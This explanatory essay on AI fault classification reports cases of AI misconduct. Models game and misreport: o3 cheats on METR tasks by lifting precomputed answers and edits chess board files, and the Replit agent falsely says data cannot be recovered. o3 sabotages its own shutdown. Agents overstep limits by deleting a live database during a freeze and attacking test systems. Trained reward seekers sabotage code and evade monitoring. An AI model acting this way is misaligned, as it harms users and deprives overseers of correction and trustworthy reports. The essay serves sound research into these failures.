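Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same best policies in every training situation. If training may produce any agent that is optimal in those situations, it may produce one that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere, even if the feedback was never wrong. For example, a model trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer who made no mistakes, could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. The proof shows that such a failure is possible, but not how likely it is, because real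 training methods are more likely to produce some of these agents than others.

The best reply is that the objection confuses the reward with the situations in which the agent received it. CoinRun's reward is a rule that applies to every level, including levels that nobody generated, and it gives zero to an agent that runs past the coin. Koch and colleagues use the original reward to separate the two kinds of fault, as does Richard Ngo in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). If competent but unwanted behavior scores highly on that reward, the reward was wrong, and if it scores poorly, the agent has misgeneralized. By this test, the CoastRunners reward was wrong, because circling the lagoon scored 20% above human players, while the CoinRun agent misgeneralized.

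A critic could answer, correctly, that a reward the agent never received cannot have influenced it, which is a good reason to locate the fault in the choice of levels. Varying the levels repaired CoinRun without any change to the reward. In CoastRunners, adding courses with the same scoring would still have made circling the best behavior wherever the targets allowed it. The choice of levels could also be called part of the specification, though the developers would have to make the same repairs under either label. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* treats this as a choice about how to divide responsibility between the reward function and the training process. The working scheme divides it according to whether a model that perfectly satisfied the reward would still have failed, which puts the two games in different rows.

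The reply works less well when the reward is a human judgment. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the ratings as well as the intended goal did. That would be a training fault. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the advice on stealing, which would be a specification fault. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that raters had scored such answers inconsistently, and Shah and colleagues don't settle which fault it was.

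Ngo's essay suggests asking how much the developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the behavior. If correcting a few ratings would have been enough, the reward was mainly at fault. If the model would have behaved the same way despite many corrections, the cause lies mainly in how it generalizes. But answering this question for InstructGPT would require the original ratings and probably a good deal of retraining. Outside investigators usually don't have the ratings or the means to retrain the model, so it will often be harder for them to establish where a language model's learned goal came from than to establish that it exists.

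### Predicting the learned goal

In 2022, Shah and colleagues could say that training might produce the intended goal or a different one, but they could not say which. Research since 2025 has moved from showing that goal misgeneralization happens to preventing, detecting and predicting it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses how to prevent such failures. Regret is the difference between the best reward an agent could have earned in a level and the reward it did earn. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so an agent that misses the coin in only one level out of 100 still averages 0.99, and training does little to correct it. Its regret in that level is 1, the maximum, so training to minimize the worst regret concentrates on levels where the two goals require different behavior. The method still requires a training environment that can produce those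 levels.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a decision tree that people can read. In one small game, the goal was always in the top right corner during training. Before testing the agent with the goal elsewhere, the researchers could see from the tree that it had not learned to look for the goal. But in that test the agent got stuck, which by the standard of Shah and colleagues is closer to a capability failure than to a wrong goal.

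The most useful new work for tracing a goal's origin is by Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and color in a maze. Most of the agents went through two stages with a different object in each. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which it reached first. They gave every object a score for each agent, so that

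*P*(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

An object that scores one point higher than another, for instance, has a 73% chance of being chosen. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so training had not required their preferences to be this consistent.

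Shape usually mattered more than color, but in an earlier maze experiment by Koch and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow gem almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem. Intuition is evidently a poor guide to which feature an agent will pursue. Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second did not reward them, and that reversing the two stages could change the result considerably. A model of this process with only a few variables predicted an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy.

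These are toy mazes, but developers also train language models in several stages, with different data and rewards in each. If early goals persist there too, an investigator who examines only the last reward may look for the fault in the wrong place. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers a hint of this. A language-model agent moving through a grid reliably picked up a key when it needed one to open a door, but keys also influenced its path when they were useless. The paper conjectures that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task in the prompt did not always override this association.

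## Coding models that cheat on their tests

A coding model's reward often comes from automatic tests, and training can teach the model to exploit gaps in those tests, just as it taught the CoastRunners boat to exploit the lagoon. Unlike with the boat, an investigator can ask a language model what its developers wanted and can tell it beforehand not to cheat. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tried both on o3, the OpenAI model that had also sabotaged its own shutdown. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, METR, June 2025) describes the results.

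METR tested o3 on two sets of tasks. HCAST consists mostly of software tasks that take a skilled person from a few minutes to many hours. RE-Bench is a small set of open-ended research problems, such as making a program run faster, where a better solution earns a higher score. METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST and 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, which asks for a faster version of a script that trains a language model, o3 cheated every time. The rates probably differ because RE-Bench generally lets the model see how its work will be scored, and HCAST mostly doesn't.

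Another RE-Bench task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. METR's scoring code computed the correct answer in advance to check the model's answer. o3 traced back through the running scoring program, found the correct answer and returned it without computing anything. It also disabled the command that makes the clock wait for the chip to finish, so the measured time was meaningless. METR had seen similar behavior in 2024, when it asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up the training script. The model skipped the training, copied the finished reference model and altered the numbers slightly to make the copy look freshly trained.

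When METR told o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, the instruction made little difference, and o3 still cheated in most runs. METR also asked o3 afterwards whether its conduct matched what the user intended, and o3 said no all ten times.

### Tasks too hard to solve honestly

This seems to be evidence that o3 had not simply reached the limit of its abilities. Finding a precomputed answer inside someone else's scoring program takes considerable skill, and o3 could identify, at least when asked, that the user did not want it to do this. These are roughly the Codex paper's two conditions for misalignment.

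It is less certain, though, that o3 met the first condition, that the model could have done what the user wanted. Its skill at cheating doesn't show that it could have written a faster program. In some experiments it clearly could not have succeeded honestly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes one by Palisade Research in which models had to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. o3 won no games by normal play, and in 88% of its runs it interfered with the game's environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs.

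When a task is impossible, the user wants the model to make an honest attempt and say plainly that it failed. All current models can write such a statement. A capability limit therefore explains why o3 lost at chess, but not why it edited the board. The same distinction applies to RE-Bench, where an honest but mediocre program still earns some credit. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent experiment, reports that o3 cheated in all ten runs on the training-script task. After a change to the instructions, seven out of ten runs looked like genuine attempts, which suggests that o3 could at least try the task.

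Difficulty still matters because it seems to prompt cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a model a security task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable, since agents that cannot finish a task often look for another way to complete it. Models can also cheat when a task is hard but not impossible. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes models exploiting the scoring system on GSO, a set of realistic but demanding tasks that involve speeding up software.

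In dependability terms, the tendency to cheat is a dormant fault, and its activation pattern is a hard task combined with access to the scorer. This would explain how a model can seem honest on easy work. An investigator who finds that the task was too hard needs to record both the capability limit and, in a second entry, what the model did next.

### Doing what the prompt rewards

Ward draws a different conclusion from the chess games: "Nothing malfunctioned." The models pursued their objective through a loophole nobody had meant to leave. On this reading, cheating satisfies the literal wording of a prompt that asks for the lowest running time or a win, so the problem is a specification fault in the prompt, not a fault in the model.

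If that is right, a clear prohibition should end the cheating. METR's results with o3 are evidence against this, as is the independent experiment, where clarifying the instructions made no difference and only an instruction with more information about the situation helped. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models on adaptations of the METR and Palisade tests. o3 cheated by far the most, often even when told not to, though the results were quite sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

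The largest test of prohibitions gives the rival reading more support. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 security tasks under three prompts and had all 1,518 runs audited individually. When the prompt didn't mention cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% under that prompt to 8.5% under the strictest one, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

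A prohibition removed about three-quarters of the cheating. Much of the original cheating consisted of searching the internet for published solutions, which a person might also think acceptable unless told otherwise. An unclear prompt explains those runs well but is a poor explanation for the rest. Eight models still passed by cheating under the strictest prompt, four cheated more under at least one of the warnings, and the methods shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure. The threat of automatic failure, like the points offered for shutting down, was both an instruction and an incentive, so the drop in cheating could also have come from models optimizing only for their scores.

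Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied what agents could see of their teammates' work. The 17 experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and the shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. An agent working out the local rules from the evidence might well do that. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, even though the label was evidence that cheating would not be accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Neither literal obedience nor a fixed goal explains all of these results, and plain imitation probably explains some of them.

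If the models were only following the prompt as they understood it, they should regard what they did as permitted, but o3 did not. AISI's results are less clear, because its models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. A run in which the model calls its cheating allowed does not meet the second Codex condition until someone shows that the model knew better. However, AISI also found runs in which the model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, so in those runs at least, it had noticed the problem before it acted.

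The rival reading is therefore correct for many individual runs but not as a general account. It also doesn't address why a model would treat a request for a faster program as a request for a lower measured runtime, a question that matters more to a developer.

### Two meanings of reward hacking

"Reward hacking" is a confusing name for what o3 did, because METR was not training it, so a high score on RE-Bench could not change its parameters. Likewise, a coding agent receives no reward for deleting a failing test in a customer's project. These models act in a way that would have earned a reward during training.

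During training, the fault is in the test. Suppose a program passes if it ends without reporting an error, and a model discovers that it can end the program before any checks run. Under the working scheme's rule, this is a specification fault. Training then strengthens whatever produced the early exit. In deployment, the fault is the tendency to exploit tests that the model learned in training. The customer's tests may also be easy to tamper with, but the model tampers with them because of that tendency.

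Anthropic observed the first turning into the second in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic attributes this to other training tasks whose prompts did mention one. The model also learned to get a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

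In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. In the 2004 taxonomy, this would be an ordinary human-made development fault. Anthropic says that tasks a model can cheat on, or can complete only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior.

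A formula from evolutionary biology shows why impossible tasks are especially harmful. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track how common a trait becomes as training proceeds. In its simplest form, if training reproduced each kind of attempt in proportion to its reward *r*, the share *z* of attempts showing the trait would change by

Δ*z* = Cov(*r*, *z*) / (average *r*)

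where the covariance measures how far reward and trait go together. Take ten attempts at a coding task, of which two cheat and pass. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0.

| Honest attempts that pass | Average reward | Covariance | New share of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 1.0 | 0 | 20% (unchanged) |
| 2 of 8 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 50% |
| 0 of 8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 100% |

On an easy task, cheating has no advantage over honest work and does not spread, but on an impossible task, only attempts that cheat are rewarded. These numbers are invented, and a real training step changes a model far less. If no attempt cheats, the covariance between cheating and reward is zero, and cheating cannot spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* also found in simulations that a trait could spread without earning any reward itself, as long as it tended to accompany good answers.

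### What else a cheating model learns

Anthropic has twice deliberately trained models to cheat to find out what else they would learn. In the first study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues took a model that had learned only to predict text and taught it ways to cheat, either by training it on documents that described them or by describing them in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's collection that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The cheats included ending the program early with a signal that means success and returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything a test compares it with.

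The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests for quite different kinds of misconduct. When asked to help with a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. In half of its responses to simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned. None of the coding tasks had rewarded either behavior. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in chats, but some of the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent.

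MacDiarmid and colleagues also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. The tests and the rewarded behavior were the same, so the tests alone cannot explain the wider misconduct. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for doing something it takes to be forbidden becomes more inclined to do forbidden things, while one that has permission learns only that this exercise allows shortcuts. An investigator therefore cannot assume that two models with identical cheating records learned the same goals. The result also partly supports the rival reading, since a model that cheats with permission is doing what it was told.

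The study shows that faulty tests can lead to wider misconduct, but it gives little evidence of how often they do, because Anthropic had selected the vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks. The second experiment came closer to ordinary training. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a large model trained on 80 real tasks. Models had cheated on each task in at least one actual training run, or reviewers had found that they could. The trained model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do harm for them. It tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring so that it could cheat.

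Anthropic ran its simulated security tests on the same model from before this training and on several of its public models, and only the model trained to cheat went as far as attacking simulated outside systems. Comparing a model with its own earlier version gives good evidence about where a behavior came from, because most other things about the two versions are the same. A copy given the same amount of training on 80 sound tasks would be a stricter control. The experiment also concentrated faulty tasks that ordinary training mixes with sound ones, so it represents a bad case rather than a typical one. Anthropic does not think that cheating in training is the only cause of alignment problems, and it found that training tasks designed to teach good conduct could substantially reduce both cheating and the pursuit of reward.

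### Siding with the grader

Calling the tendency a "learned goal" doesn't specify the goal. A model might have learned a few tricks, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, and apply them without considering reward. Or it might work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and points out that neither tendency implies the other. A reward-seeker may behave well when it believes its grader rewards good behavior.

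They needed a way to change what a model believes about its grader without writing it in the prompt, where the model might distrust it or take it as an instruction. So they trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and papers. For the first copy, the documents implied that graders reward one way of writing a loop in the Python language, called a list comprehension, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary for-loops. For the second copy, they swapped the preferences. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured

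grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader likes them) − (share of comprehensions when the other authority likes them)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both preferences and negative for one that followed the user's. Setting the grader's preference against the user's matters because a model that had merely learned that comprehensions are popular would write more of them in both cases, which would not create a gap.

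Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late versions, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The method also worked on an open OpenAI model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat. The gap was 86 points in that model, compared with 33 in the original. The gap changed much less in a second model, where the cheating was less firmly established.

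The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded had far more influence on whether the late version of o3 kept its promise than on whether the early version did.

This is probably the best evidence against the idea that models only do what the prompt rewards. The two copies received the same tasks but behaved differently because training had given them different beliefs about graders. But the o3 versions never went to customers in that state, and the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The replication may have failed because Olmo's training was too short,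 too narrow or cleaner.

Varied training may partly explain why coding models cheat on their tests. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggested the same. If there are 100 kinds of task that each need a different trick, any one trick is useful in only a hundredth of the training, but finding out what is being scored is useful in all of it.

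This complicates the lesson of CoinRun, where varying the levels trained the agent out of running right because running right failed in some of the new levels. Seeking reward never fails during training, however varied the tasks, because reward is what training measures. More variety therefore removes narrow wrong goals but may favor the broad goal of seeking reward.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The security company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for many current models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a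 boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The middle and upper rates in the table below come partly from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
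| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All of these models faced the same scenarios, so flaws in the scenarios cannot explain a gap this wide. If the prompts simply rewarded cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra should have cheated too. Most of the difference must come from how developers made the models.

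Ability may account for some of it. Flash is Google's line of faster and cheaper models, and weaker models will more often face tasks they cannot finish honestly. But AISI's tests suggest that ability is not the main factor, because the rate of cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability. All five models it tested cheated at times. The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases. AISI concludes that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape the behavior. The recent history of OpenAI's models is consistent with this. Forkast reports that when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol earlier in 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously evaluated. GPT-6.2 Sol now has the second-lowest rate in the table. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison,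 but if cheating were a fixed feature of capable models, it would be surprising for it to change this much within a year.

"Training" in that broad sense still covers several possible origins. A developer with a high rate may have rewarded cheating through faulty tests, which would be a specification fault. Or it may have had sound tests but too few examples of an agent stopping at a boundary, which would be a training fault. A developer with a low rate may have cleaned up its tests, or it may have left them faulty and trained the cheating away afterwards. Anthropic reports both cleaning up its tests and adding training in good conduct. The published rates are not enough to tell which of these happened at a given developer. That would take training records, which only the developers have.

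A low rate of cheating also doesn't prove that a model has the intended goal. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that seeks its grader's approval will avoid cheating wherever it judges that the grader is probably looking for it. An honest model would likely have a rate like GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, but so would a reward-seeker that recognized the scenarios as tests. Repeating the experiment with the two copies on Astra would help to distinguish these explanations. Vaid's method of letting an agent see a teammate get away with cheating would also help, since agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing this.

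## Degraded answers and deleted files: three incidents of 2025

A scheme with a column for learned goals is useful only if investigators can also leave that column empty. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's models gave worse answers for several weeks, a Google agent lost a user's files, and an agent on Replit, a platform for building apps by chatting with an AI, deleted a company's live database. Some users suspected bad faith in each case. All three incidents can be explained without a wrong goal, although nobody has ruled one out for Replit.

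### Three faults in Claude's servers

Complaints about Claude began in early August, when Anthropic found them hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback. By late August, developers were sharing examples of broken code and contradictory answers on social media. Some speculated that Anthropic was throttling its models or had quietly changed them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Others accused the company of saving money on computing, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted. They were alleging what the 2004 taxonomy calls a deliberate fault, and their suspicion was reasonable, since customers cannot see which hardware or model version answers them.

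Anthropic replied in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it never intentionally lowers quality "as a result of demand or other factors". A week later, in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), it traced the decline to three bugs in the software that runs the models.

The first bug was a routing error. Starting on August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

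A fault in a small share of requests can affect many users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one bad answer. The chances were not independent, because the routing was "sticky" and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

The second bug corrupted the output. On August 25, Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

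The third bug affected how Claude picks its next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and ordinary software then discards the very unlikely ones and draws from the rest at random. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" 95%, "located" 3% and "Lyon" 2%. If the software mistakenly drops "Paris" and rescales the other two, it will pick "Lyon" 40% of the time, even though the model still gives "Paris" 95%.

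Anthropic had already seen the most probable token go missing in December 2024 and had written a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch between two levels of numerical precision, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper defect in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chips were processing together and how Anthropic had configured the model. Anthropic confirmed that the defect affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

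The eight viewpoints are enough to classify these bugs. The third bug involves two faults, the compiler defect and the decision to remove the workaround, so it gets two columns.

| Viewpoint | Routing error | Wrong configuration | Compiler defect | Removed workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | Development | Operational | Development | Development |
| Boundaries | Internal | External | Internal | Internal |
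| Cause | Human-made | Human-made | Human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Objective | Non-malicious | Non-malicious | Non-malicious | Non-malicious |
| Intent | Non-deliberate | Non-deliberate | Non-deliberate | Deliberate |
| Capability | Probably accidental | Probably accidental | Probably accidental | Probably accidental |
| Persistence | Permanent | Permanent | Permanent | Permanent |

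The configuration fault counts as operational and external because Avižienis and colleagues treat a wrong setting on a running system as something its administrators do to it from outside. All four faults are permanent, even though the symptoms came and went, because each stayed in place until somebody removed it. The compiler defect was also elusive, since the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the behavior changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. The engineers never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway, so for that model the cause is hypothesized rather than adjudged.

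The load-balancing change of August 29 is not in the table. It made the routing fault active more often but was otherwise sound.

In the table, "deliberate" means that engineers knowingly removed a safeguard they thought they no longer needed. That was an ordinary bad decision, very different from what users suspected. However, the compiler's shortcut did trade accuracy for speed, though it should have affected only the least likely tokens. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

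In the working scheme, all of these are operating faults with nothing wrong in the model. The best evidence is that customers who used the same models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services never had the second or third problem, which would be strange if the models were at fault. Anthropic also restored quality without retraining anything. The evidence is weaker for the routing error, because Anthropic does not explain in the postmortem why the long-context servers answered short requests worse.

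### Why the evaluations missed it

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers check some outputs by hand, and tries the change on a small group of users. None of these checks caught the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token may not lower the score for the whole task. In dependability terms, the bugs caused errors that often didn't lead to a failure a benchmark could count.

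The evaluations were also noisy. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score may vary by several questions by chance, and at a misrouting rate of 0.8% only about four questions would reach the wrong server. There might be none if the benchmark bypasses the routing that customers' requests go through. Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests that bypassing this routing was part of the problem.

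User reports could have filled the gap, but they were inconsistent because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

One criticism is that Anthropic relied on the wrong kind of test. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests". A unit test checks one component against a known answer, for example whether the selection step keeps the most probable token. This would need less computation and be more exact than evaluating the whole model. It might still have passed here, because the compiler defect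 appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding conditions.

Seven months later, quality fell again even though unit tests passed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this decline, in March and April 2026, to three changes in the company's coding agent and related products. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten delays, which it later called "the wrong tradeoff". On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept erasing Claude's earlier reasoning during a session. On April 16, it added a prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions, and a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations.

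By then, some users felt "gaslit", Fortune (2026) reported. They had a better case than in 2025 because Anthropic had deliberately traded quality for speed in the first change, although it had announced this in the product. The erased reasoning is more instructive for an investigator. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it repeated itself and chose tools oddly. Anyone who had only the transcripts might have attributed this to a limit in the model's capability, when the fault was in the software that managed its memory.

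### The folder that was never created

Gemini CLI lets Google's Gemini model run commands on a user's computer. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new one. Gemini correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but Gemini continued as if it had worked, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*.

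The failed command was an external fault for the agent. It led to an error when the agent began treating a nonexistent folder as real, and the error spread into the move commands. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file, so each file probably took the missing folder's name in turn and replaced the one before it. If so, the first move did no lasting harm, and the service failed at the second, which destroyed the first file. This would also explain why one file survived.

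Gupta then looked for the new folder but could not find it. *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which Gupta posted under the name anuraag2601, quotes Gemini's output that it had failed "completely and catastrophically". According to that output, the first command "likely failed silently" and the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". This explanation was partly a guess. If the database's account is right, most of the files no longer existed.

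The type of fault depends on whether Gemini received the error message and how it responded. If the tool never passed the message on, the main fault is an operating fault in the software around the model, although a careful agent would still have checked that the folder existed. If Gemini received the message but misread it, the fault is a capability limit. Gemini may also have read the message correctly and continued anyway, as the agents studied by Wang and colleagues often did when they saw evidence against their beliefs.

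The tests for a capability limit are, in principle, easy to apply here. An investigator would show Gemini the output of the failed command, without the rest of the task, and ask whether the folder exists. A wrong answer would suggest that Gemini could not read the output. If it answered correctly, the investigator would rerun the session from just after the failure on a disposable copy of the files, say 50 times with the original output and 50 times with a plain statement that the command had failed. If Gemini moved the files in most of the original runs but stopped when the message was plain, poor reading would be the best explanation. If it moved them either way, a learned tendency to press on would become more plausible.

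Neither Google nor Gupta appears to have published such an experiment. Outsiders who want to run one could start with Gupta's public bug report and a record of the full conversation, which the AI Incident Database links to and describes as purported.

A capability limit is the best provisional entry for the model until someone runs the test. Everything Gemini did makes sense if it believed the folder existed, and its plan would have worked if the folder had existed. Gemini could surely list a folder's contents if asked, so "could not have done the intended thing" must be read carefully. The error may have been a slip that Gemini makes in, say, one run out of 50. The scheme has no separate value for slips, so it seems most sensible to record them as limits of reliability, with the rate if anyone has measured it.

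The deletion can also be read as the result of a wrong goal. *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, complains that the agent deleted a folder called "Claude-code-experiments", named after a competitor's AI. When the user asked whether it hated Claude, Gemini denied any rivalry but used a folder called "claude" as its example of something that gets deleted. This is very weak evidence, since the name was already in the conversation. A misread command would destroy the files whatever the folder was called. Renaming the folder and running the session again would help test the theory.

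OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, calls Gupta's incident a malfunction, which is a less dramatic label but not much more informative. The entry also combines the incident with a security flaw in the same tool that could let data leak unnoticed. That flaw is a vulnerability, which an attacker would have to exploit, whereas Gupta lost the files without any attack.

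### The database deleted during a freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had been building an app with Replit's agent for over a week. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. During a "code and action freeze," the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent then wrote that it had run unauthorized commands.

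The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. But a Replit guide quoted by The Stack says that the platform's rollback function covers "any database changes". Lemkin eventually tried it against the agent's advice, and it worked, as the software engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts. Some early coverage repeated the agent's claim as fact. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, for example, reported that Replit had no rollback features for the project and that "everything was lost".

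At least three readings of the deletion are possible, and each calls for different evidence.

| Reading | Evidence needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had lost the instruction or did not understand it | The exact text the model received before the command, and its answer when asked whether that text allowed the command | Keep the instruction in view and spell out what a freeze covers |
| The agent understood the instruction and overrode it | Reasoning before the command that mentions the freeze, and reruns in which the model recognizes the conflict but goes ahead | Retrain the model |
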